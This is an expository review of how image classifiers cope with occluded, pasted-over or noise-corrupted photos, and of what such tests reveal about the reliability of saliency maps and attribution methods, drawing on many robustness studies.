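Two networks with similar accuracy on intact photos can differ greatly on incomplete ones. DeiT-S classifies 79.9% of intact ImageNet photos correctly, and ResNet50 classifies 76.1%. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided the photos into 196 squares and blacked out a random half of the squares in each. DeiT-S still classified 70% of the photos correctly, but ResNet50 got only 0.1% right, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, classified 37% correctly with 90% of each photo missing.

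The transformers were also more robust when the black squares covered mainly the object or mainly the background. Naseer and colleagues then compared the networks' internal representations of intact and half-covered photos. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50, so covering half the photo changed ResNet50's representation much more.

Shitole and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50. It did only slightly worse than VGGNet, so a well-chosen fifth of a photo was usually enough for it. This result and ResNet50's collapse in Naseer and colleagues' experiment can both hold, because the two experiments hid different things. Each patch in the 7 by 7 grid covers four of the small squares that Naseer and colleagues used, and randomly removing half the squares leaves all four in place only about one time in sixteen. A sufficient set of several patches will therefore almost never survive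 whole, and a network that has many such sets for a photo can lose them all at once.

The edges of the squares probably accounted for some of the drop in performance. Shitole and colleagues rounded the borders of their patches to avoid sharp corners, but still found that blurring the hidden area worked better than blacking it out. They suspected that black areas create false edges, which lower the network's confidence. Hiding a random half of 196 squares creates many such edges. The squares also coincide with the patches that DeiT-S processes as separate tokens, which may have given the transformer an advantage.

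The contrast between 0.1% and 70% is consistent with the counts of 297 and 2,408 sub-explanations, but it does not prove that compositional behaviour protects a network, because the transformers were trained on more heavily altered images than the standard ResNet50. Jiang and colleagues also included three ResNet50s trained with modern methods. These had 10 to 11 explanations per photo and 332 to 592 sub-explanations, compared with 6.8 and 297 for the standard ResNet50. Comparing one of these three with DeiT-S would better separate the effects of training from those of design.

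*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) comes closer to such a comparison. The researchers trained their own DeiT and ResNet networks of similar accuracy, then altered individual patches instead of removing them. DeiT handled natural corruptions better but was easier to fool with adversarial patches, whose pixels an attacker has tuned to cause a wrong answer. Robustness to a missing part does not guarantee robustness to other changes in the same place.

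### Different networks need different regions

When confidence is low, the 90% rule can accept a set of patches that the network assigns to the wrong class. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 on the full photo, a set of patches qualifies at 0.27, even if another class gets 0.60. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) therefore requires only that the network's top answer stay the same. Its software covers large blocks of the image in various combinations, splits up the blocks that matter, and ranks the pixels. It then restores pixels in order of rank until the original answer returns. The weakness of this rule is that the network's confidence in that answer can be very low.

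They applied it to 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photos. The largest ConvNeXt and EVA networks (EVA is a family of large transformers) needed about 5% of the image on average, while the older Inception networks needed 23% to 25%. In *EXP-CAM*, a 2025 paper, about 2% of the pixels in one photo of an otter, mostly on the face and fur, were enough to preserve the label with high confidence. In a photo of several otters, the method found a separate region for each animal, so hiding one otter would probably not change the label.

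It is unclear whether needing so little is good or bad. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the large networks have overfitted, meaning that they rely on narrow details of the training data. But they also point out that a network can reach such a small set only if it copes with images that are almost entirely blank, which no training photo resembles. The networks with small sets were more accurate on ordinary photos than the Inception networks, at 88% to 89% compared with 80% to 84%. The study did not include photos with natural occlusion or another distribution shift, so it can't tell us which interpretation gives the better forecast. (Networks can also give confident answers on scraps of an image that mean nothing to a person.)

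The position of the pixels is no more reliable a guide to a network's output than their number. For one photo, an EVA network and a ConvNeXt network had sufficient sets of similar size in nearly the same place, but EVA labelled the photo "home theater" and ConvNeXt labelled it "television". The five networks that the researchers compared most closely all labelled a grey fox as a hyena. Their sufficient sets lay around the middle and rear of the body and left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. A saliency map of any of these sets would highlight the fox, even though the label was wrong.

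Different networks usually rely on different parts of the same photo. Kelly and colleagues measured the similarity of two sets of parts as twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas, so identical sets score 1. Between the best networks of the five families, the average score was only 0.14 to 0.30.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, found similarly little agreement between networks with a different method. They adjust a mask in many small steps, keeping the network's output on the visible part close to its output on the full photo and penalizing large masks. They replace everything outside the mask with distorted and blurred content from the same photo. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. Masks for a small transformer and a small ConvNeXt had an IoU of 0.13.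 Repeating the procedure on the same network with different random starting conditions gave an IoU of about 0.6, so the disagreement between networks is not just noise in the method.

The regions themselves were largely enough to preserve the classification. In a test with two transformers, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with values estimated from them. The original class still had an average probability of 74% for one transformer and 76% for the other. With SmoothGrad, a method that averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, the average was only 14%. The comparison shows that gradient maps are a poor way to find which pixels are enough for a network to classify an image. A small change to a pixel can strongly affect the score even when the same information is available elsewhere in the photo.

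Even when two networks' saliency maps overlap little, one network may still be able to classify a photo from the region the other's map highlights. Jiang and colleagues tested this by gradually revealing a blurred photo to one network, starting with the brightest parts of another network's map. They averaged the first network's confidence over the process, on a scale where 0 corresponds to the fully blurred photo and 1 to the intact one. VGG19, a version of VGGNet, and ConvNeXt-T each scored about 0.95 on their own maps. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 on VGG19's maps, while VGG19 scored 0.65 on ConvNeXt-T's. So ConvNeXt-T, the newer network, could often use evidence that its own map would not have ranked first. A dark area on a network's map may well contain evidence that the network could use if the bright area were hidden.

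### Blur, grey paint and leaves

All these experiments replace the missing part with something, and the choice of replacement affects the results. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, removed the bird from 1,000 photos in four ways and had a classifier identify the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photos. It was still 26.4% with the bird blurred and 13.3% with the bird painted grey, partly because the outline remained visible. Accuracy fell to 8.9% when software replaced the bird with plausible background, and to 4.4% when random noise replaced it.

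Covering the background can lower a classifier's probability for the correct class more than covering the object does. In one example, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Painting irregular patches of the background grey, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. An attribution method that relies on such images may credit the background with an effect caused by the grey paint. Filling the same patches with realistic content often caused a smaller drop.

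Blurring may leave too much information in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photos, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. Li reports using a stronger blur for the I-GOS maps and checking that the network's confidence on the blurred image was close to zero.

The choice also changes how compositional a network appears. When Jiang and colleagues repeated part of their study with grey patches instead of blurring, Swin-T's average number of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T went from having 24 times as many as ResNet50 to about six times as many. Its explanations also went from larger than ResNet50's to smaller. The conclusion that transformers without distillation have more sub-explanations held up, but the size of the gap depends partly on how parts of the image are hidden.

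Outside the laboratory, objects are usually hidden by something with its own texture, such as a leaf, a cloud of smoke or another object. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2025) tested how much this texture affects a classifier that distinguishes 29 types of military tank. The classifier was a transformer that had learned general features from a huge image collection before being trained on clear photos of tanks. The researchers generated irregular, cloud-like masks and filled them with plain grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of cover, from none to the whole image, and their measure of how much the saliency map fell on the covered area.

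| Cover | Average accuracy | Saliency map on the covered area |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 36.5% | 37.5 |
| Smoke | 28.0% | 41.4 |
| Vegetation | 25.9% | 47.5 |
| Rubble | 23.9% | 47.2 |

The masks hid the same amount of the tank in each case, so the extra errors must come from what the masks contained. When vegetation or rubble covered part of the tank, the saliency maps also highlighted more of the cover and less of the visible parts that had been bright in the clear photo. A map of the clear photo contains no information about the cover, so it is a doubtful guide even to which regions will influence the classifier's answer when the tank is partly hidden.

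Testing this classifier with grey squares, the usual laboratory method, would have overstated how well it handles obstructions. The evidence is limited because the researchers used only 41 test photos and pasted in the obstructions instead of photographing tanks behind them. Since the classifier copes better with grey cover than with textured cover, their remedy detects areas that look unlike clear photos of tanks, paints them grey, and estimates how much of the image is covered. It then passes the image to whichever of 11 classifiers was trained with about that much grey cover. This raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points over the classifier trained only on clear photos, and by 6.4 points over one trained on photos with obstructions.

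## Mosaics of photographs and pasted objects

Leaves in front of a tank hide part of it and also add content to the image. Researchers have studied the effect of added content with two kinds of collage. In the first, a mosaic, they tile several whole photographs into one input and check whether the saliency map for a class falls on the tiles that show that class. In the second, they paste a small natural image into a photograph, as with the copyright tag on the sports car, and check whether the label changes.

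### Scoring a map on four tiles

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, made mosaics from four photographs that the classifier had not seen in training. Two of the photographs show a target class $c$, such as cats, and the other two show different classes. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive values that lies on the two target tiles, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

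$$F = \frac{R_c(x_1) + R_c(x_2)}{R_c(m)}$$

$R_c$ is the sum of the positive values over a tile or over the whole mosaic $m$. A map unrelated to the class would score about 0.5, because the target tiles cover half of the mosaic.

The grid pointing game allows each class only one tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, again score a tile by its share of the map's positive values. If these values add up to $T_i$ on tile $i$ in a grid of $n$ by $n$ photographs, the score of that tile is

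$$L_i = \frac{T_i}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_{n^2}}$$

An evenly spread map scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for four tiles. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when each was shown alone, so each tile should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

Suppose the positive values in the map for "peacock" add up to 48, 12, 30 and 10 on the four tiles. If the first two tiles show peacocks, the Focus score is (48 + 12)/100 = 0.60. If only the first tile shows a peacock, the grid score is 48/100 = 0.48. The Focus score is higher, but it is only slightly above its chance level of 0.5, while the grid score is almost twice its chance level of 0.25. In both cases, it remains to be explained why the positive values on the third tile, which shows no peacock, add up to 30.

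Arias-Duart and colleagues checked that their Focus score depends on what the classifier has learned. Grad-CAM maps of a trained cat-and-dog network had an average Focus of 0.94 over 2,812 mosaics. The average fell to 0.49 when they replaced all the network's learned weights with random numbers, and to about 0.5 when they randomised only the last layer.

### How the attribution methods ranked

They then compared six attribution methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets: cats and dogs, artworks sorted by material, indoor scenes, and ImageNet. Grad-CAM had the highest average Focus in eight of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, and LRP in three. LIME had the highest in one of the six combinations where they ran it. It hides random sets of superpixels and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The table shows three of the combinations. Grad-CAM++ is a variant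 of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently.

| | Cats and dogs, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.97 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.8% | 60.7% | 36.2% |

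Arias-Duart and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are close to random, which is probably too harsh on integrated gradients. Grad-CAM has an easier task because it stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to the last layer, the two methods located the right tile about equally well. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. On VGG11, a small relative of VGGNet, integrated gradients at the pixels did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer when the blur was wide enough. The pixel-level maps already contained the information about the right tile, but fine-grained noise obscured it.

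Coarseness also affects tests of whether a map's brightest point lies on the object. Maps made from superpixels often have hundreds or thousands of equally bright pixels, and the map scores a hit if any one of them is on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and a similar method lost most of their advantage when the researchers picked one of those pixels at random.

There is a simple reason why Grad-CAM suits mosaics when the network is a ResNet. A ResNet averages each feature map $A^k$ over the whole image and adds up the averages with fixed weights to get the class score. Putting this into the Grad-CAM formula gives

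$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. Before Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, the part of the map on each tile adds up to exactly what the last layer took from that tile. If a ResNet's Grad-CAM map for "peacock" is bright on a tile with an iguana, the last layer did find evidence for "peacock" there. The remaining uncertainty is about where that evidence came from, since a unit in the last layer also draws on a wide area around its position, which can include the neighbouring tile.

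Focus also tended to rise with the accuracy of the classifier, but it didn't always rank the networks in the same order. AlexNet, the oldest of the three, had the lowest accuracy and the lowest Grad-CAM Focus on every dataset. On two of the four datasets, however, VGG16 had slightly higher accuracy than ResNet-18 but lower Focus. The accuracy figures come from ordinary validation photographs, so we can't tell from them whether Focus can predict accuracy under distribution shift.

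### The grid test in 2026

Recent papers mostly use the grid test to rank attribution methods on a fixed set of models. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for transformers that leaves out an unstable part of the gradient and averages the rest over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The paper tested it on 500 grids of four photographs that the model had classified correctly with high confidence. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) also uses 500 grids per model, as one of several tests of a method meant for very large images.

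On a standard vision transformer, DAVE placed 60% of the positive values on the right tile, compared with 58% for the best existing method and 40% for integrated gradients. On DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, the margin was larger, at 66% against 54%. These scores are well above the chance level of 25%, but even the best method put at least a third of the positive values on photographs of other classes. Scores were 84% and 88% on two B-cos transformers, whose design makes their calculations easier to trace back to the image. The same attribution method can therefore get very different scores on different models.

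Wróbel and colleagues also measured how much of the map for a single ordinary photograph fell inside the box around the object. The two tests sometimes gave very different results. On DINO, a transformer that had learned its features without labels, maps from a method called LeGrad had 82% of their positive values inside the box, but only 29% on the right tile in the grid test. LeGrad evidently located objects well in this model, but its maps hardly distinguished between classes. A map that covers the dog in a photograph may look much the same for "dog" as for another class, in which case it is poor evidence that the classifier uses that part of the image to recognise dogs.

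### What a misplaced map can mean

Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for confusions between classes using mosaics made from only two classes. They applied Grad-CAM to ResNet-18, found the pairs of classes with the lowest average Focus, and inspected the best and worst mosaics of each pair. One pair was peacock and common iguana. In a mosaic with a Focus of 0.82, the map for "peacock" lay on the peacocks. In another, with a Focus of 0.49, part of the map lay on an iguana's head, mostly on the large round scale below the ear. This scale resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers and was hardly visible in the first mosaic.

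The other pair, from the indoor scenes, was classroom and kindergarten. In a mosaic with a Focus of 0.85, the map for "classroom" fell on both classrooms. In another, with a Focus of 0.60, a classroom without tables provided little evidence for the class. The researchers saw both patterns in several mosaics. A low score can therefore mean that a cue for the target class also appears in another class, or that a photograph of the target class lacks the usual cue.

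These are useful hypotheses about the classifier's coverage, but not yet predictions of error. The round scale may add to the score for "peacock" while the rest of the animal adds far more to the score for "iguana". For their stricter grids, Rao and colleagues select only photographs that the network classifies correctly when it sees them alone. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggested training with more photographs of peacocks without visible eyespots and of iguanas with a visible round scale. They did not retrain the network or paint over the scale to see how much the scores changed.

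The attribution method can also be at fault. Rao and colleagues examined a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, where the map for one breed also highlighted the other dog. They point out that the map may be correct. The classifier receives the whole grid, and the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. Without knowing which parts of the image the network used, nobody can tell a correct map from a faulty one.

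They therefore built a version of the test, called DiFull, in which part of the correct answer is known. They passed each tile through the network separately and gave it its own class scores, so the other tiles could not affect those scores. They also placed photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. Any credit a saliency map gives the bottom-right tile for the top-left tile's scores must be wrong.

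Grad-CAM credited both corners. Because it averages the gradients over the whole grid, it loses the information about which tile they came from and highlights the relevant features wherever they occur. Input gradients and integrated gradients were almost perfect, since the gradient is exactly zero on a tile with no connection to the score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same result for gradient-based methods across seven networks. The method that did best on ordinary mosaics therefore fails a stricter test that a method with almost random results on those mosaics passes. DiFull can show that credit outside the right tile is wrong, but not whether the credit within that tile is correct.

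The mosaic itself may also be responsible. No training photograph shows four unrelated scenes, so the mosaic as a whole is out of distribution. Arias-Duart and colleagues consider only the borders between tiles to be out of distribution, and they prefer mosaics to grey squares or noise because every tile is an intact photograph. In their results, Focus tended to be higher when the two cat photographs were next to each other than when they were diagonally opposite, partly because the map spills over the borders. They placed the tiles at random, which averages out this effect over many mosaics but does not remove it from any single one.

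The argument about intact tiles is probably weaker for transformers. In a convolutional network, each early unit responds to a small area, so most of these units receive input from only one tile. In a transformer, every token can draw on all four photographs from the first layer on. The transformer may therefore represent an iguana next to three other pictures quite differently from an iguana alone, and a misplaced map could reflect an error that would never arise with a normal photograph. The direct check is to run the classifier on the iguana by itself, with and without the suspicious detail.

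### A traffic light beside a bee

In pasting tests, researchers check the predicted label instead of the saliency map. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used a photograph that a ResNet50 classified as a bee with 55% confidence. After they pasted in a picture of a traffic light, the network classified the image as a fly with 97% confidence.

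The idea for the traffic light came from generated pictures rather than a saliency map. The researchers used an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, and adjusted its internal activity until its pictures made the classifier mistake photographs of bees for flies. Ordinary adversarial patches tend to look like noise, but these pictures contained features that people can describe, such as coloured circles. A person looked through them, guessed that the classifier takes a bee with coloured balls for a fly, and chose a natural object that fitted the description.

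This is a real test of the guess because the traffic light was a natural photograph that no one had tuned. A tuned picture might fool the classifier through a hidden pattern that nobody notices. The effect is also hard to explain by pasting in general. In a separate comparison, the researchers pasted small natural pictures of a randomly chosen target class into photographs, and the average confidence in that class was only about 0.2%. However, bees and flies are much more alike than two random classes, so some of the contrast may come from the choice of classes.

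The experiment gives little evidence of how common such failures are. For nearly all class pairs, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures, chose one, and displayed the six photographs out of 50 on which it worked best. They describe this part of their work as a proof of concept.

They also compared their approach with feature visualisation, which produces pictures that maximise a class score. Pictures made for "fly" contained little that looked like a traffic light. Another of their pasted objects was blue and made the classifier label Indian elephants as African, yet the pictures made for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". The researchers attribute this to similar classes sharing most of their features. A picture made for "fly" shows many features that bees also have, and may not include the one that would change the classification from bee to fly.

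### Fifty thousand pasted patches

A year later, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced the person's guess with a search. The software again started from generated pictures, then searched 265,457 natural images for those that produced the most similar activity in the classifier, excluding any for which the target class was among the classifier's ten most likely answers. It tried the 300 closest matches on 50 photographs and kept the best ten. This takes about 15,000 test images per pair of classes, while trying every natural image would take more than 13 million.

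They knew of nine earlier examples of successful pasting on ImageNet classifiers, three from each of three projects, including the bee and the traffic light. The search found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases the patches resembled the objects that people had picked, but the search also found features that the earlier projects had not reported.

The researchers then ran the search on a ResNet18 for 5,000 pairs of similar classes, matching each ImageNet class with the five the network most often confused it with. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, such as a cardigan and a fire engine, because driving systems need to recognise pedestrians. They counted a patch as successful if it produced the target label in at least half of the photographs, after subtracting the share that already had that label.

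| Patches | Successful in at least half of the photographs |
|---|---|
| Found by the search, similar classes | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
| Best patch for each pair of similar classes | 963 of 5,000 (19.3%) |
| Cut from photographs of the target class, similar classes | 10.4% |
| Found by the search, clothing and traffic | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

For the control in the third row, the researchers cut patches from the middle of target-class photographs and screened them in the same proportion. These patches changed the label more often than the patches found by the search, shown in the first row. Pasting in a piece of the target object is therefore a more reliable way to get its label, but it is less informative, because an image that contains both objects can reasonably have either label. The patches from the search are informative when they show something other than the target object, such as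 a cat that causes the classifier to label an envelope as a carton.

Some of the patches showed much the same thing as the target class. To get a hippopotamus classified as an Indian elephant, the search selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter had failed to remove. In other cases, the ten patches had little in common, or so much in common that nobody could tell which feature mattered. The 6.9% therefore includes an unknown number of patches that reveal no surprising weakness. The rates may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have selected the patches and measured their success on the same 50 photographs per class, though at random positions.

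For all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, and for 87 of the 100 clothing and traffic pairs, at least one patch changed at least one photograph to the target label. Occasional failures are therefore easy to find with a search of this size, but failures in most photographs are uncommon for similar classes and very rare for unrelated ones. These results come from one small network and a patch covering about 15% of the image, so the rates may not hold for larger or more recent models.

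The search produces sets of pictures, and someone still has to turn each set into a prediction. Two of the clearest sets showed cats on envelopes and young children on a bicycle built for two, which the network labelled a tricycle. In stranger cases, black and white birds produced the label "killer whale", and red or orange cars produced "fiddler crab". When the researchers had a captioning model and an early version of ChatGPT summarise the patches, the summaries included the cats and the children, but for the other two sets they mentioned only birds and vehicles, without the colours.

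### Whether a saliency map could have predicted the result

Saliency maps did not guide the choice of patch in any of these experiments. The predictions came from generated pictures and the classifier's internal activity, followed by direct tests on collages. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that this is no accident. An attribution method can only score what is in the image it receives, and no ordinary photograph of a bee contains a traffic light. (They also tested 16 attribution methods on flaws that they had planted in a classifier themselves.)

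The horse classifier was different because some of the horse photographs already contained the copyright tag, so a map could mark it. A map could similarly reveal the risk from cats on envelopes if the photographs of cartons often included cats. Casper and colleagues attribute that failure to a bias in the dataset, but they attribute the failures with cars and fiddler crabs to the way the network represents images. Photographs of crabs are unlikely to contain a red car that a map could mark.

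A mosaic partly avoids this because it puts unrelated objects in the same image as the class in question. If the map for "fiddler crab" highlighted a tile with a red car, that would be a reason to try pasting the car into other photographs. The iguana's round scale is a candidate for the same test, but Arias-Duart and colleagues did not paste it onto anything.

Mosaics would probably miss some cases, though. The generated pictures that turned bees into flies looked different from those that turned traffic lights into flies, so the evidence for "fly" depends on what else is in the image. A traffic light alone on a tile might add almost nothing to the score for "fly" but still change the classification to "fly" when placed next to a bee. A saliency map made after the pasting may be bright on the traffic light, as the tank classifier's maps were on the leaves, but it would come too late to predict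 the classification.

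## Noise on the object, noise on the background

Pasting an object into a photograph tests one cue at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared how much whole networks depend on objects and on backgrounds by adding random noise to one region and leaving the other clean. They also made saliency maps for the same networks and photographs, so we can compare the maps with the networks' responses to the noise.

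The test requires an outline of every object, so the researchers built RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as ship, bird, truck and frog, with a mask that marks the object in each. They took 21 pretrained networks and trained only a new final layer for each to tell the ten classes apart. Every network classified more than 90% of the clean test photographs correctly.

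They then added Gaussian noise to the object alone or to the background alone. The noise had seven levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Ten random draws at each level for each of about 5,000 test photographs gave 350,000 trials per network.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

If noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background, the network relies more on the object. The raw difference is hard to compare across networks, because one that copes well with noise has little accuracy to lose in either case. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided the difference by the largest one possible at the network's average accuracy. They called the result relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

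$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(m,\, 1-m)}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy under background noise, $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy under object noise, and $m$ is their mean. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

If a network's accuracy is 0.80 with a noisy background and 0.60 with a noisy object, the mean is 0.70 and RFS is 0.20 / (2 × 0.30) = 0.33. Two accuracies with a mean of 0.70 can differ by at most 0.60 (1.00 and 0.40), and the actual difference of 0.20 is a third of that.

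The division can also magnify small differences in accuracy. Accuracies of 0.98 with noise on the background and 0.94 with noise on the object give an RFS of 0.50, although neither kind of noise does much harm. A high RFS therefore means only that a network is more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, not that it is robust.

Adding the same noise to every pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with total noise held equal. They found nearly identical trends.

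### Adversarial training and the background

On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. RFS was lowest for ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause wrong answers. This was surprising because earlier researchers had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such alterations.

Contrastive training also lowered RFS. It teaches a network to represent related inputs similarly, such as two altered copies of a photograph (SimCLR) or a photograph and its caption (CLIP). SimCLR had the second-lowest RFS. As the noise grew, the RFS of transformers rose while that of ResNets stayed roughly the same, which suggests that transformers can reduce their reliance on a badly corrupted background. The transformers also did well when the researchers painted the background grey, whereas SimCLR and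 the adversarially trained ResNets lost the most accuracy.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offered an explanation based on a simple linear model. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker's budget $\epsilon$ limits the overall size of the change (an $\ell_2$ attack), the attacker can shift the output by at most

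$$\epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights. Suppose an object cue and a background cue always have the same value in the training data. A weight of 1 on the object cue lets the attacker shift the output by $\epsilon$. A weight of 0.5 on each cue gives the same output on ordinary images, but the attacker can now shift it by only about $0.71\epsilon$. Training against this attacker therefore rewards the model for using the background.

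The advantage disappears if the budget limits how much each cue can change separately (an $\ell_\infty$ attack). The largest shift is then $\epsilon\sum_i|\theta_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ in both cases. In the linear model, $\ell_\infty$ training increased reliance on the background only when the background cues had a larger scale than the object cues.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each kind of attack. Using ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy dropped when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger drop than ordinary ResNets. One $\ell_2$ ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

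The $\ell_2$ networks also had lower RFS, which fell further with larger attack budgets, so the noise test correctly predicted which networks a change of background would harm more. The same weakness appeared on ObjectNet's real photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes from unusual angles, where the adversarially trained networks did worse than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. They showed no such extra loss when blur, noise or other corruption affected the whole image but left the usual background in place.

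### Saliency maps of the same networks

Moayeri and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps aligned with the objects in RIVAL10. They kept the pixels that scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and computed their IoU with the object mask. The average IoU was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed widely. Four other measures, including the share of the map's total brightness that lay on the object, did not clearly separate the networks either, although some groups stood out.

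| Networks | Sensitivity to the object in the noise test | Alignment of the saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNets | Lowest | High |
| DeiT transformers | Much lower than ViT | High |
| ViT transformers trained on labels | High | Generally low |
| CLIP transformers | Lower than ViT | Lowest |

ViT is the standard vision transformer, and DeiT has nearly the same design but was trained on fewer, more heavily altered images. The saliency maps and the noise tests give matching results for the CLIP transformers but conflicting results for the other three groups. Someone who chose a network by its maps might well have picked an adversarially trained ResNet, the type that depended most on the background.

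Grad-CAM is partly responsible, since it gives much patchier maps for transformers than for ResNets. A comparison between the two designs may therefore reflect the method more than the networks. But this doesn't explain the result for the adversarially trained ResNets, which have the same design as the ordinary ones.

One possible reason is that Grad-CAM reads a late layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of images, one with a cue such as a water background and one without it. At each layer, they took the network's activity at the cue's location in the first image and replaced it with the activity from the second. They then measured how much of the cue's effect on the class score disappeared:

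$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}^{\mathrm{wd}}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\backslash q})}$$

The numerator is the drop in the class score $z_c$ after the replacement at layer $l$, and the denominator is the drop after removing the cue $q$ from the image. In deeper layers $W_l$ fell and stayed low, so replacing the activity at the original location no longer undid the cue's effect. Wang and Lu's result suggests how a saliency map could mislead, although they did not test any. If information about the water has already spread to the positions that cover the ship, Grad-CAM will mark the ship and miss the water's contribution.

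Adversarial training also makes a network's input gradients look more meaningful to people, which could make its saliency maps more convincing without making its decisions more like people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) showed 60 participants images generated to make adversarially trained classifiers disagree. Another 17 adversarially trained classifiers matched the participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

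### Sorting photographs to find background cues

The maps were more useful for comparing photographs than for comparing networks. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the photographs by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background. The lowest-ranked photographs showed ships with water or coastlines, and birds with twigs, branches or feeders. The network had misclassified some of them. In the noise test, many networks were more sensitive to background noise than to object noise for the same two classes.

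Even here, the choice of measure mattered. One measure was the share of the object covered by the brighter part of the map. Ships and birds scored relatively high on it, and Moayeri and colleagues think this is because it favours small objects. A map can also score high on this measure by covering the whole object along with much of the background.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) had earlier used maps in a similar way on a larger scale. People used saliency maps to inspect features that a network had learned, and judged whether each belonged to the object (core) or not (spurious). They labelled 1,000 features as core and 160 as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. The researchers could then add noise to the marked regions to measure how much a network depended on them.

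### Comparisons across more networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models. They measured what they call object focus by how much accuracy a model loses when backgrounds from other classes replace the original ones. Models with higher object focus tended to be more accurate and more robust to attacks, image corruption and unfamiliar styles. Like RFS, object focus is measured by testing models on altered images, without saliency maps.

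Their results cast some doubt on how general the finding about adversarial training is. Across 11 pairs of models, average object focus was 0.93 with adversarial training and 0.94 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mix of attacks and model designs may explain this, since the earlier effect was clearest in ResNets trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

Hesse and colleagues also found a conflict between object focus and attention maps. The attention maps of DINO, the transformer that learned without labels, are known for following the outlines of objects. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), these maps had an IoU of 45.9% with the objects, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels. Yet in 13 comparisons, models that learned without labels had lower average object focus (0.88 compared with 0.93) when only their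 final layer was trained on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that attention maps may be unreliable explanations.

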